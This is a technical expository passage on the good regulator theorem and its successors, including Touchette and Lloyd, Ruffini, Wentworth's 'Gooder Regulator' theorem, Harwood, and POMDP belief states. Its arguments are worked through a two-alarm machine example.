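The regulator of an unstable system, by contrast, must keep taking in new information. In a chaotic system small differences grow, so uncertainty about the state increases by itself. If the range of possible positions doubles at every step whatever the regulator does, the entropy rises by 1 bit per step and B is −1. The regulator must then take in at least 1 bit per step to keep the entropy from rising. Touchette and Lloyd worked this out for the logistic map, a one-line equation that can produce chaos. In their example, a controller holds the system near an unstable point by making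 small changes to the equation's parameter.

According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to more general, convex cost functions. Low entropy alone doesn't guarantee good regulation, because an outcome can be steady but harmful. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a related result in biology, where the number of signalling events limits how well a cell can control fluctuations in its numbers of molecules.

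### Shared information between programs

Entropy and mutual information require a probability for each state. Ruffini wanted a theorem that applies to a single run of a single system, so he replaced entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(z) of a record z is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A record of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits. Kolmogorov complexity also reflects regular change, which the entropy of a single reading does not. If a room's temperature alternates every hour between 19 and 21 °C, a short program prints the whole record.

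In Ruffini's scheme the world and the regulator are both deterministic programs, here W and C. They exchange signals for a fixed number of steps and produce a record, such as the hourly temperature of a room. Let z_on be this record, and let z_off be the record when the regulator's output is stuck at 0. The improvement is

Δ = K(z_off) − K(z_on)

and a regulator is good if Δ is positive. The information that the two programs share is

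J = K(W) + K(C) − K(W,C)

which is the number of bits one saves by describing them together. On Ruffini's definition, the regulator contains a model of the world if J is positive, apart from an error term that grows with the logarithm of the programs' lengths.

The theorem also needs a prior probability for each program. Ruffini gives a program of ℓ bits the probability 2^(−ℓ), so that each extra bit halves it. For any world and regulator that would produce the observed record, he then concludes that

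P(W,C | z_on) ≤ c · 2^(J − Δ)

where c is a constant. The proof has three steps. First, the probability of a pair, given the record, is about 2^(K(z_on) − K(W,C)), because longer explanations are less likely. Second, K(W,C) equals K(W) + K(C) − J by definition. Third, the world's program must be at least about as long as K(z_off), since running it with the regulator off prints z_off. Substituting these gives an exponent of at most J − Δ − K(C), plus a constant, and Ruffini then drops K(C), which can only weaken the bound.

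Ruffini describes this result in words of very different strength. In his abstract, he writes that a large Δ means that pairs with high shared information are "favored". In his introduction, he writes that regulation "forces" the world and regulator to depend on each other, and in the version published in 2026 he adds that the regulator "must carry" information about the world. "Favored" is correct in a limited sense. If two pairs both explain the record, and their worlds are equally long and their regulators are equally long, the pair whose world and regulator share one more bit is about twice as probable.

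The argument does not justify the word "must", as Ruffini partly concedes. In an appendix, he shows that a simple record can arise by chance even when the world and the regulator share almost no information, and that the complexities of the two records from a single run can't establish that J is positive. This is why he turned to probabilities.

The probabilities still don't show that a good regulator must share information with the world. The term Ruffini drops, K(C), matters because a regulator can't share more bits than its own program contains. A regulator of 1,000 bits that shares 990 of them with the world has J − K(C) = −10, and so does a regulator of 10 bits that shares none. With K(C) restored, the theorem gives both the same bound for the same Δ. It favours regulators that have a short description given the world, and any short regulator has one.

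A version of the reset device shows how far Δ can exceed J. Suppose a world's program contains N random bits, which it prints unless the regulator sends a 1, in which case it prints N zeros. The regulator always sends a 1. Then Δ is about N, which may be in the millions, but J is at most a few bits because the regulator's program is only a few bits long. Each such world has a probability of about 2^(−N), as the theorem requires. But there are 2^N of them, one for each string of N bits, so their combined probability doesn't shrink as N grows.

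This contradicts Ruffini's conclusion, in both versions of his paper, that the total probability of all pairs in which J falls short of Δ by k bits or more is at most a constant times 2^(−k). His theorem limits the probability of each pair separately, so it can't limit the total when there are so many pairs. Touchette and Lloyd's bound allows for reset devices through the term B, but Ruffini's theorem has no corresponding term.

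No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Ruffini suggests compressing the two records with ordinary software such as gzip and comparing the compressed lengths. He also suggests using this test to find agents, by drawing different boundaries between a possible regulator and its surroundings and looking for the one with the largest Δ. But the software may compress the output of a short random-number program no better than real noise, which can make Δ look large when it is close to zero. Even when Δ really is large, it does not distinguish a regulator that shares a lot of information with its environment from one that presses a reset button.

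### Taking in information without having a belief

The input sense of "model" has firmer support, because Touchette and Lloyd's bound can be rearranged as

I(S;R) ≥ H(S) − H(Z) − B

If a task requires a larger reduction in entropy than B, the regulator's actions must carry information about the state, and the bound gives a minimum number of bits. This requirement holds however the regulator is built. If B is large enough, as it is with a reset device, the minimum is zero. So whether a regulator needs any information depends on what its actions can do as well as on its task.

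Even when the minimum is above zero, the information need not come through a sensor. If nights are cold and days are mild, a heater on a timer can run when it is cold without measuring the weather. Its actions carry information about the weather because someone set the timer correctly. The bound concerns the correlation between state and action, while the input sense also requires the regulator to take the information in. A timer does so only if its clock counts as an observation.

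Taking in information does not by itself give a regulator a belief. The distribution P(S|R) appears in the proof of the bound, and Touchette and Lloyd describe a feedback controller as a blind one that acts on this distribution instead of the original one. But whoever analyses the controller can calculate the distribution, and nothing in the proof requires the controller to store it or respond to it. The number of bits also does not determine how the regulator uses them. In the house with two thermometers, a controller that follows only the wall thermometer has no model in the belief sense, even though its action carries 0.53 bits about the weather.

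The two senses of "model" are more alike when a regulator has to use its information efficiently. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that measures how far a system is from its target and then shifts it back. Suppose the error follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the sensor adds independent noise with the same spread. The reading then carries 0.5 bits about the error. If the controller shifts the system back by the full reading, it replaces the error with the sensor's noise, which has the same spread, so the entropy doesn't fall. If it shifts the system back by half the reading, the variance halves and the entropy falls by the full 0.5 bits. Half the reading is also the mean of the posterior distribution, so a controller that uses all its information acts as if it had calculated its best estimate of the error, although a lever with a fixed two-to-one ratio would do the same.

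## Deciding as if from a belief distribution

Conant and Ashby's theorem covers regulators that can work out the system's state S exactly. When the observation X leaves S uncertain, a good regulator's action can at most be a function of the posterior distribution P(S|X). Wentworth proved a theorem of this kind in 2021 for regulators that maximise expected utility, and Harwood proved one in 2025 for regulators that minimise entropy. Both assume a condition that excludes unnecessary complexity and conclude that a good regulator has a model in the belief sense.

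### A machine with two alarms

Suppose a machine is faulty with probability 1/2. Each of its two alarms rings with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound, and the alarms make their errors independently. The regulator observes the alarms and either stops the machine or lets it run. The loss is 3 for a needless stop, 7 for a missed fault, and 0 for a right decision.

If p is the probability of a fault given the alarms, the expected loss is 3(1 − p) from stopping and 7p from running. Stopping therefore has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.3.

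| Alarms ringing | How often | Probability of a fault | Average cost of stopping | Average cost of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 6.59 |
| First only | 0.16 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Second only | 0.16 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 0.34 | 0.06 | 2.82 | 0.41 |

The best policy is to stop the machine if either alarm rings, which has an average cost of 0.68. A regulator that could observe the fault directly would have a cost of zero. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, call such a gap irreducible because no better use of the same observations can close it. They also show that the gap is zero whenever a single action is best in every state that the observation leaves possible, even if the state remains uncertain.

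### Same posterior, same choice

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth starts from the fact that a policy's expected utility is a weighted sum over observations. The regulator can therefore find the best action for each observation separately. Given observation x, the expected utility of action r is

Σ_s P(s|x) Σ_z P(z|r,s) u(z)

where u(z) is the utility of outcome z. The observation appears only in P(s|x). If two observations have the same posterior, every action has the same expected utility under both, so an action that is best for one is best for the other.

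This argument assumes that the observation affects the outcome only through the state and the action. Suppose the first alarm also opens a valve that cools the machine and makes a fault harmless. A fault is still equally likely whether the first or the second alarm rings alone, but running the machine is now safe in the first case and dangerous in the second. Counting the valve as part of the state fixes this. Meng and colleagues make the same assumption explicit by requiring S to include every physical variable relevant to the decision.

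When two actions are equally good, the regulator could still choose one for the first observation and the other for the second. Wentworth excludes such regulators because their variation is unnecessary, much as Conant and Ashby excluded random choices that did not worsen regulation. Every optimal regulator without unnecessary variation therefore chooses its action as a function of P(S|X). If X determines S, the posterior assigns probability 1 to a single state, so the action is a function of the state, as in the 1970 theorem.

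With costs of 3 and 7, there are no ties, because none of the three posteriors equals the threshold of 0.3. Every optimal regulator must then stop the machine when either alarm rings alone. If each kind of mistake instead costs 5, the threshold becomes 0.5, which is also the probability of a fault when only one alarm rings. Stopping the machine and letting it run then have the same expected cost, so a regulator can ignore the second alarm and stop the machine only when the first one rings. This policy is still optimal, with a mistake one time in five and an average cost of 1.

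This regulator is optimal, but it has no model in the belief sense, since it responds differently to two observations that lead to the same posterior. Its policy varies unnecessarily by Wentworth's standard. But it is the simplest optimal regulator in a more ordinary sense, because it needs only one alarm, while any optimal policy that depends only on the posterior needs both. An engineer who wanted the cheapest adequate device would build the one the theorem excludes. The simplicity condition therefore needs more justification here than it did for coin tosses, since producing those requires something extra.

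### Minimal entropy

Wentworth was unsure whether the result would hold for a regulator that minimises entropy, because its best choice for one observation can depend on its choices for others. He compared this to embedded agency, the problem of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

Suppose the machine example has three kinds of outcome: right decisions, needless stops and missed faults. A regulator that follows only the first alarm produces them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. If it stops the machine when either alarm rings, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.18 and 0.02, and the entropy is 0.82 bits. If it stops the machine only when both ring, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.02 and 0.18, and the entropy is again 0.82 bits, the lowest that any policy can reach. So when only the second alarm rings, the regulator's best response is whatever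 it does when only the first rings.

Harwood, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, showed that this interaction doesn't prevent a proof. Suppose that, on seeing x, a regulator takes action r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took r₁ on seeing x, and B the distribution if it always took r₂, with its responses to all other observations unchanged. The actual distribution is then a mixture of the two, and because entropy is concave,

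H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B)

If A and B differ and the regulator really does randomise, the left side is strictly greater. There are four cases:

- If H(A) is lower than H(B), the regulator should always take r₁.
- If H(B) is lower, it should always take r₂.
- If the entropies are equal but the distributions differ, either action alone is better than any mixture.
- If the distributions are the same, randomising makes no difference, and the simplicity condition removes it.

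A regulator that is optimal and has no unnecessary randomness is therefore a deterministic function of X, even if the outcome is partly random.

Showing that the regulator's action is a function of the posterior requires comparing different observations. Harwood deals with this step briefly, by appeal to a similar argument, which we can fill in by treating the observation itself as a coin toss. When exactly one alarm rings, knowing which one gives no information about the fault. A regulator that stops the machine for the first alarm and lets it run for the second therefore produces the same outcomes, equally often, as one that tosses a fair coin whenever a single alarm rings. The four cases then apply to that coin. Either the two actions lead to different distributions of outcomes, and the regulator isn't optimal, or they lead to the same distribution, and varying the action is unnecessary.

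The simplicity condition rules out less here than in Wentworth's theorem. Under expected utility, it must exclude regulators that trade needless stops for missed faults when the two are equally bad. Under minimal entropy, it excludes only variation that leaves the probability of every outcome unchanged. For example, when both mistakes carry a penalty of 5, the regulator that follows only the first alarm meets every condition of Wentworth's theorem except simplicity, but it is 0.1 bits worse by Harwood's measure of success.

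On the other hand, a posterior is less useful to a regulator that minimises entropy. Someone maximising expected utility could work out what to do from the posterior, the utilities and the effects of each action, but someone minimising entropy would also need to know which outcomes are common on other occasions. When one alarm rings, for example, a posterior of 0.5 isn't enough to determine whether to stop the machine, because each action is part of some optimal policy. The action is still a function of the posterior, but the right function depends on the whole problem.

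### What the equivalence leaves open

Both theorems establish only an equivalence in behaviour, so a switch that closes when either alarm rings is enough for the machine. An observer can't infer the posterior from the action, because the machine stops whether the probability of a fault is 0.94 or 0.5. Nor can an observer infer that the regulator has the right probabilities. Suppose a regulator uses Bayes' rule, but its designer wrongly assumed that 40% of machines are faulty. Its posteriors for two, one and no alarms are then 0.91, 0.4 and 0.04. These lie on the same sides of the threshold as the correct ones, so the regulator makes the same decisions. Any assumed frequency of faults between about 31% and 87% leads to the best policy.

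So much can vary partly because a choice between two actions depends on a single number, the difference between their expected costs. Stopping the machine costs 3 − 10p more than running it, and the regulator needs only the sign of this difference. If there were fifty kinds of fault, the posterior would contain fifty-one probabilities, but the choice would still depend on one number. A regulator that responds only to that number has a model in the belief sense, because the number is a function of the posterior.

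In his theorem about memory, Wentworth adds information that arrives later, and so tries to turn the equivalence into a claim about what the regulator stores.

### Belief states in control theory

Control theorists had used posterior distributions in this way before Conant and Ashby wrote, to solve partially observable Markov decision processes. In such a process, a hidden state changes over time, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the regulator receives imperfect observations. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) traces the standard solution to *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965). Subramanian and Mahajan (2019) also cite Striebel's 1965 paper on sufficient statistics. An early successor, *The Optimal Control of Partially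 Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973), illustrated the problem with machine maintenance.

The difficulty is that the record of past observations and actions keeps growing. The solution is to replace the record with a belief state, which is the posterior distribution over the present state given everything so far. If b is the present belief, the regulator takes action r and then observes x, the new belief is

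b′(s′) ∝ P(x|s′) Σ_s P(s′|s,r) b(s)

where ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1. The sum predicts the next state, and the factor in front of it applies Bayes' rule to the new observation. The old observations don't appear, because b already contains whatever they revealed about the state.

For example, suppose the regulator decides each morning, after checking the alarms, whether to run the machine that day. A sound machine develops a fault overnight with probability 0.1, and a faulty one stays faulty. Stopping the machine doesn't repair it, and nobody learns of any damage until the end of the month. If neither alarm rings on the first morning, the probability of a fault falls to 0.06, then rises overnight to 0.15. If one alarm rings on the second morning, the probability stays at 0.15, because the ringing alarm and the silent one cancel out. The regulator should therefore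 let the machine run, even though it should have stopped the machine if one alarm had rung on the first morning. If both alarms had rung on the first morning, the probability on the second would be 0.95, and the regulator should stop the machine.

The simple switch no longer works because the right response to an alarm now depends on the past. But the regulator does not need to record which alarm rang on which day. The current probability of a fault is a sufficient statistic for the decision, meaning that it contains all the relevant information from the past.

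Subramanian and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They call a summary of the past an information state if it is enough to predict both the expected reward of each action and the next summary. Their proof works backwards from the last decision, where only the immediate reward matters and the regulator can predict it from the summary. One step earlier, the regulator must also consider the reward it can expect afterwards, but that depends only on the next summary, which it can predict from the present one. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so a regulator loses nothing by deciding from the summary alone.

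A belief state meets both conditions, but so do other summaries, including the complete history, which Subramanian and colleagues call a trivial information state. Others contain less than the belief state. In one of their examples, the system has two parts that change independently, and the reward depends only on the first. The first part alone is then an information state, although it can't be used to predict what the regulator will observe of the second. If the machine had a decorative light that flickered at random, a belief about the whole system would cover both the fault and the light, but the regulator could ignore the light.

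Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calls these classical results constructive. They show that an optimal regulator *can* decide from a belief state, but not that it must have one. Wentworth's theorem goes further than sufficiency when the best action is unique, because every optimal policy must then respond the same way to observations with the same posterior. When actions tie for best, sufficiency guarantees only that some optimal policy does this, and the simplicity condition rules out the others.

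The step from "can" to "must" also faces a practical difficulty. Sinha and Mahajan (2024) point out in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that calculating a belief state requires the probabilities that govern the system. A regulator that is still learning doesn't have these probabilities. The paper describes regulators that instead update some other internal state, such as a list of the last few observations and actions. Such a list is usually not an information state, so a regulator that relies on it may perform worse than one with a belief state. In the machine example, a regulator that remembered only today's alarms would sometimes make the wrong choice.

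Whether beliefs are sufficient also depends on the goal. According to *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018), their sufficiency rests on the linearity of expected values, and a regulator that cares about the risk of large total losses may need more information. Suppose the machine's owner knows the losses so far and will go bankrupt, at a further cost of 1,000, if total losses exceed 10. On the last day of the month neither alarm rings, and the probability of a fault is 0.06. An owner who has lost nothing should let the machine run. An owner who has already lost 7 should stop it, because a needless stop would bring the total only to 10, while a missed fault would bring it to 14. The two owners have the same belief about the machine but should act differently. Beliefs become sufficient again if the state includes past losses, as with the cooling valve.

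### When the average is enough

In linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, the best-known problem of this kind, the regulator needs only the mean of the posterior. The state depends linearly on its previous value and the regulator's action, the cost is quadratic in state and action, and the disturbances and sensor errors are Gaussian.

A single decision shows why the mean is enough. Let S be the amount by which a room is too warm, in degrees, and suppose the regulator's action changes the temperature by R. A draught then adds a random amount with mean 0 and variance σ², so the final error is Z = S + R + draught. The cost is Z² + λR², where λ is the price of using energy. If the posterior has mean μ and variance v, the expected cost is

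(μ + R)² + v + σ² + λR²

The best action is R = −μ/(1 + λ). The variance v adds the same amount to the cost whatever the action, so it doesn't affect the choice. If λ = 1 and the best estimate is that the room is 2 degrees too warm, the regulator should cool it by 1 degree, whether the estimate is accurate to a tenth of a degree or to 3 degrees. A regulator that knew S exactly would use the same rule with S in place of μ.

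This pattern also holds over many steps, where engineers call it the separation principle. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a 2026 text, splits the design into a rule and a filter. For a regulator that sees the state, the best rule is to multiply the state by a fixed schedule of gains. The filter is a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate of the state with each measurement. Applying the rule to the estimate gives the optimal regulator. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) calls such a result "far from obvious". Early treatments often overlooked that a nonlinear policy could itself make the state's distribution depart from a bell curve.

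Unlike with the alarms, one can sometimes recover the posterior from the action here. The variance of the Kalman filter's error doesn't depend on the measurements, so an engineer can calculate it in advance, and the mean then determines the whole bell curve. If the state is a single number and the gain isn't zero, the action determines the mean and therefore the posterior. But the regulator can produce the action without calculating a distribution, as the lever does by halving a noisy reading.

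The mean is no longer enough if the actions differ in how uncertain their results are. Meng and colleagues consider a choice between two actions that each send an object to some point on a plane, where the cost is the squared distance from a target. If both actions would bring the object to the target on average, but one scatters it more widely, the regulator should choose the other. For each history h of observations, the difference in expected cost at target g is

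κ(h) − 2g·d(h)

where d(h) is the difference between the two average landing points, and κ(h) is the difference between their average squared distances from the origin. These three numbers (d has two components) are enough to choose the better action for any target, however complicated the hidden state may be.

The mean can also be insufficient when actions affect what the regulator learns. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) studies sensors whose readings depend on the product of state and action, and finds that estimating the state and then applying the usual rule is no longer optimal. In the simplest such case, the sensor gives only noise when the action is zero. If the estimate is zero, the usual rule takes no action and so learns nothing, however uncertain the estimate is. A small action might provide enough information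 to be worth taking, but the regulator needs the variance as well as the mean to judge that.

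## When a regulator must store a belief distribution

A lever that halves a noisy reading behaves as if it had calculated a posterior mean, but no part of it stores that mean. To draw a conclusion about what is inside a regulator, Wentworth gave it a limited memory. The second half of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* sets out four conditions under which the memory's contents must correspond one-to-one with the posterior distribution P(S|X). This result is often called the "Gooder Regulator" theorem. Of the theorems so far, it gives the strongest support for a claim about a regulator's internal structure.

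### Two rounds of information

In the one-stage theorems, the regulator observes X and acts at once. In Wentworth's new set-up, it observes X, keeps only a summary M, and loses access to X. It then receives new information Y and chooses its action R from M and Y alone. Y determines which "game", as Wentworth calls it, the regulator will play. The outcome Z depends on the state, the action and Y.

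The machine with two alarms fits this scheme with a small change. Suppose the alarms ring or stay silent overnight, and the regulator learns in the morning whether the machine has an ordinary job or a rush job. For an ordinary job, the losses are the same as before, 3 for a needless stop and 7 for a missed fault, so the regulator should stop the machine when the probability p of a fault is above 0.3. For a rush job, the losses are reversed. Stopping then has an expected loss of 7(1 − p) and running has an expected loss of 3p, so the regulator should stop only when p is above 0.7.

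| Alarms ringing | How often | Probability of a fault | Ordinary job | Rush job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.34 | 0.94 | stop | stop |
| First only | 0.16 | 0.5 | stop | run |
| Second only | 0.16 | 0.5 | stop | run |
| Neither | 0.34 | 0.06 | run | run |

If every job is ordinary, the memory M needs two values, one for "at least one alarm" and one for "none". Their probabilities are 0.66 and 0.34, so M has an entropy of 0.92 bits. If rush jobs also occur, the regulator must tell two alarms from one, so M needs three values and has an entropy of 1.58 bits. A complete record of the alarms has four values and an entropy of 1.90 bits. The extra 0.32 bits record which alarm rang on the 32% of nights when only one did, and neither kind of job requires that information.

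The three memory values match the three posteriors, 0.94, 0.5 and 0.06. The theorem says that this always happens when its conditions hold.

### Why the memory matches the posterior

Let a strategy be a complete plan that gives an action r(y) for every possible task y. After the observation x, the expected utility of a strategy is

Σ_y P(y) Σ_s P(s|x) Σ_z P(z|r(y),s,y) u(z)

As in the one-stage theorem, x appears only in P(s|x). Wentworth assumes for simplicity that one strategy is strictly best after each observation. The proof has two parts.

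*If two observations have the same posterior, they have the same memory value.* Each strategy has the same expected utility after either observation, so the same strategy is best for both. If the memory M had different values for the two observations, merging those values would lower its entropy without reducing expected utility. This contradicts the assumption that M has the lowest entropy possible for an optimal regulator.

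*If two observations have different posteriors, they have different memory values.* By assumption, the best action for some task differs between the two posteriors. If both observations had the same memory value, the regulator would have the same information when that task arrived, so it would respond the same way in both cases and be wrong in at least one. This contradicts the assumption that it is optimal.

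So two observations lead to the same memory value exactly when they give the same posterior. This is what Wentworth means when he calls M isomorphic to P(S|X).

He adds that the theorem still holds when several strategies tie for best, although he doesn't work through the details. The first half does hold. With one kind of job and a loss of 5 for either mistake, a regulator that follows only the first alarm is still optimal, but it now ranks below one that stops the machine when either alarm rings, because it needs more memory. It must store 1 bit, since the first alarm rings half the time, while the other stores 0.92 bits. The first half holds in general because entropy is concave. If two observations with the same posterior have different memory values, giving one of them the other's value always lowers the entropy, provided the right one is changed.

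The second half needs a stronger assumption when there are ties. With losses of 5 and 5, stopping is the only best action at a posterior of 0.94, while both actions are equally good at 0.5. Because stopping is a best action in both cases, one memory value can serve for both posteriors. Two posteriors need different memory values only if there is a task for which they have no best action in common.

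For any two different posteriors p and q, there is a task in which the regulator should act differently under each. Suppose it can decline a bet, for a utility of 0, or accept one that pays p(s) − q(s) − c in state s, where c = ½ Σ_s [p(s)² − q(s)²]. The expected payoff of accepting is ½ Σ_s [p(s) − q(s)]² under p and minus that amount under q, so the regulator should accept under p and decline under q. *Natural Abstraction*, a 2023 post that extends Wentworth's theorem, also proves it by showing that for any two different posteriors, some utility function separates them. A real regulator may never face all these tasks.

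### What each condition contributes

Wentworth's theorem requires four conditions. The regulator must decide optimally. It must receive information in more than one round and store that information until it acts. Its memory must be as small as optimal decisions permit. Finally, the later information must be able to select among sufficiently varied tasks.

A regulator that doesn't have to be optimal can do without a memory. It can stop the machine for every ordinary job and run it for every rush job, with an average loss of 1.5. A regulator with the three-valued memory has an average loss of 0.68. Wentworth's conditions minimise memory only among regulators that are already optimal, so it isn't obvious that the lower loss is worth the storage. Suppose the two kinds of job are equally common, and each bit of memory adds as much to the total as one unit of loss. The total is then 0.68 + 1.58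 = 2.26 with the three-valued memory, but only 1.5 for the regulator that forgets the alarms.

A regulator must store a belief distribution only if it doesn't know the task when it observes X. If it already knows that the next job is ordinary, it can decide overnight and store only the word "stop" or "run". If the alarms' lamps stay lit until morning, it needs no memory, since it can look at them again. A regulator that reacts immediately, such as a switch between a thermometer and a heater, also needs no memory, and only the one-stage theorems apply to it.

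Wentworth's formula also treats Y as independent of both X and S. Later evidence about the fault need not undermine the theorem, since the regulator can usually combine it with the stored posterior by Bayes' rule. But suppose the first alarm's 80% reliability is an average that includes nights when a loose wire makes it ring at random, and a morning report reveals whether last night was one of them. If it was, and only the first alarm rang, the probability of a fault is 0.2, because the second alarm was silent. If only the second rang, the probability is 0.8. Both observations gave the same posterior overnight, yet an ordinary job now requires "run" in the first case and "stop" in the second. A regulator that stored only the overnight probability of a fault couldn't tell the two cases apart. The theorem holds here only if S includes the condition of the wire.

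If the memory needn't be minimal, the regulator can keep the complete record of the alarms. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), a survey of both fields, notes that belief distributions are generally difficult to compute and handle. Wentworth's minimum covers only the number of bits a regulator stores and excludes the work of computing them. A regulator with plenty of storage and a slow processor might therefore do better to log everything and put off calculating until it is clear which calculation is needed.

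A task with a threshold requires the regulator to distinguish two posteriors only if the threshold lies between them. A hundred kinds of job with thresholds between 0.06 and 0.5 would still require only two memory values, because none of them would separate 0.5 from 0.94. Two thresholds are enough to separate all three posteriors if one lies between 0.06 and 0.5 and the other between 0.5 and 0.94. Even a single task can require three memory values if the regulator has many possible actions. Suppose it sets a dial to a number r between 0 and 1 and loses (r − S)², where S is 1 for a faulty machine and 0 for a sound one. The best setting is r = p, so each posterior requires its own action and therefore its own memory value.

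Replying to a comment on his post, Wentworth explained that this condition requires each difference in the state to change the best strategy, not just affect performance. For example, suppose the state also includes whether a delivery will be late, and a late delivery adds 2 to the day's loss whatever the regulator does. A regulator that gets an early warning has no reason to remember it, so its memory would contain less than the posterior over the whole state. The theorem therefore applies only if S leaves out everything that affects no decision, so "a model of the environment" can be at most a model of the parts that affect decisions in the regulator's tasks.

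### A count can serve as the belief

Wentworth concludes that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior", apart from a free choice of encoding. The encoding must be an isomorphism, which here means that each posterior has a distinct label. The labels need not be probabilities or even numbers. M could be the number of alarms that rang (0, 1 or 2) or one of three coloured lights.

*Natural Abstraction* argues that M alone does not contain all the information in the posterior, because systems with different posteriors can have the same optimal memory. If each alarm were right nine times in ten, the probabilities of a fault would be 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. With the original alarms and only 40% of machines faulty, they would be the 0.91, 0.4 and 0.04 calculated earlier. In both cases the best memory is the count of alarms. An engineer who found "1" in the memory couldn't convert it into a probability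 without knowing how reliable the alarms are and how common faults are. Last night's alarms don't reveal either fact, so a minimal summary of those alarms doesn't need to include either one.

Some of the missing information may be in the policy. With only ordinary and rush jobs, the best rule is the same whether 50% or 40% of all machines are faulty, so one can't tell from the policy which is true. A third kind of job, with a threshold of 0.45, would distinguish the two cases. After one alarm, the posterior is 0.5 if 50% of machines are faulty and 0.4 if 40% are, so the regulator should stop the machine in the first case and run it in the second, even though the count is the same. With a job for every possible threshold, one could read each posterior off the rule.

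*Natural Abstraction* concludes that an agent able to do as well as possible at any task must contain the whole posterior between its memory and its policy. But the policy's share can be fixed before the agent observes anything. A designer who had calculated the probabilities could install the right rule, so that the regulator would only have to count.

The count is still closer to a belief than three coloured lights are, because it gives the logarithm of the odds on a shifted scale, much as the height of a mercury column gives the temperature. An alarm is four times as likely to ring if the machine is faulty as if it is sound, and four times as likely to stay silent if the machine is sound as if it is faulty. If k alarms ring, the odds of a fault are therefore 4^(2k − 2), which is 16 to 1 for two alarms, even for one, and 1 to 16 for none.

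Not every count satisfies the theorem. Suppose that faults can develop overnight, as in the earlier example, and that the regulator observes the alarms on two mornings before it learns the task. If exactly one alarm rings over the two mornings, the probability of a fault is 0.15 if it rings on the second morning and 0.07 if it rings on the first. If some job has a threshold of 0.1, a regulator that stores only the total will sometimes make the wrong choice, so an optimal memory must give more weight to recent alarms.

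This constraint on what a regulator stores gives an investigator something to test for, which Conant and Ashby's theorem did not. A commenter on Wentworth's post proposed searching an agent for the parts of its internal state that persist from the first round of information to the second. A physiologist who found those parts could check whether they take the same value after observations that lead to the same posterior, and different values when the posteriors differ.

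But a memory that passed this test need not contain beliefs. The three memory values also correspond to three plans: stop for either job, stop only for an ordinary job, or run for either job. In the proof, the memory matches the posterior only because both match the best strategy. The theorem therefore applies equally to a regulator that remembers "a fault is as likely as not" and one that remembers "stop if the job is ordinary, run if it is a rush". If an unfamiliar kind of job arrived, a regulator that stored probabilities could calculate what to do, given the new losses, while one that stored plans would have no plan for that job. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a fixed set of tasks and a regulator that already does as well as possible at all of them.

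### Predicting utility instead of the state

One might also object that a regulator which maximises expected utility needs to predict utility, but can do so without predicting the state. The success of model-free reinforcement learning appears to support this view.

The objection is correct for a regulator with a single task, which may not even need to predict utility. For an ordinary job, the expected loss from stopping the machine is 0.18, 1.5 or 2.82, depending on how many alarms ring. Storing this prediction would require a memory with three values, but the decision requires only two.

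The situation changes when the regulator doesn't yet know its task. The expected loss of an action in a given task is the sum of the posterior probabilities of the states, each weighted by the loss in that state, so each predicted loss gives one linear equation in those probabilities. With fifty possible faults and a no-fault state, there are fifty-one probabilities to determine. If the states' consequences differ enough between tasks, the predictions give fifty independent equations, which are sufficient because the probabilities must also add up to 1. A regulator that could predict all these losses would have the equivalent of the whole posterior, even if its designer had thought only about utility.

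*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reaches a parallel conclusion about models of how an environment changes. It treats two models as equivalent if they give the same results in value calculations for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that assign values to states. A model can therefore be acceptable even if it is wrong about the environment in ways that don't affect those calculations. Adding policies or functions narrows the set of acceptable models, and when all policies and functions are included, only a perfect model is acceptable.

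So the disagreement is about how varied a regulator's tasks are. Wentworth's theorem assumes, without evidence, that they are varied enough to separate every pair of posteriors. If two observations lead to posterior probabilities of 0.500 and 0.501, some task must have a threshold between them. A wall thermostat has only one task, so it doesn't meet this condition. An animal that might have to feed, hide or fight in the same place needs to remember more about it than an animal that only feeds there, but even its tasks may still not separate every pair.

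### Regulators that are neither optimal nor minimal

No real regulator is likely to meet the conditions on optimality and memory exactly. Without minimality, half of the proof still shows that an optimal regulator with enough varied tasks must give different memory values to observations with different posteriors, though it may also store other things. In principle, someone who knew the probabilities involved could then calculate the posterior from M. But they could also calculate it from a complete log of the observations, which few people would call a model. Minimality rules out such a log, so the theorem is much less interesting without that condition.

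*Regret Is Weighted Forgetting* (Bennett, 2026) shows exactly how much a slightly suboptimal regulator loses by merging observations when it chooses between two bets. For each group of merged observations, the calculation adds up the losses from always making the first choice, then the losses from always making the second, measuring each loss against the best choice for the individual observation. The smaller total is the loss that no policy can avoid.

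The same method works for the machine. Suppose a regulator faces a rush job but stores only whether at least one alarm rang. If one did, always stopping the machine adds 0.64 to the average loss, because stopping is the wrong choice after a single alarm. Always running it adds 0.82, because running is the wrong choice after two. Stopping is therefore the better policy, and it raises the average loss for rush jobs from 0.68 to 1.32. Merging the two single-alarm observations adds no loss, since they require the same choice. Nayebi proves a related lower bound on the losses of agents whose memories merge histories that call for opposite and confident bets.

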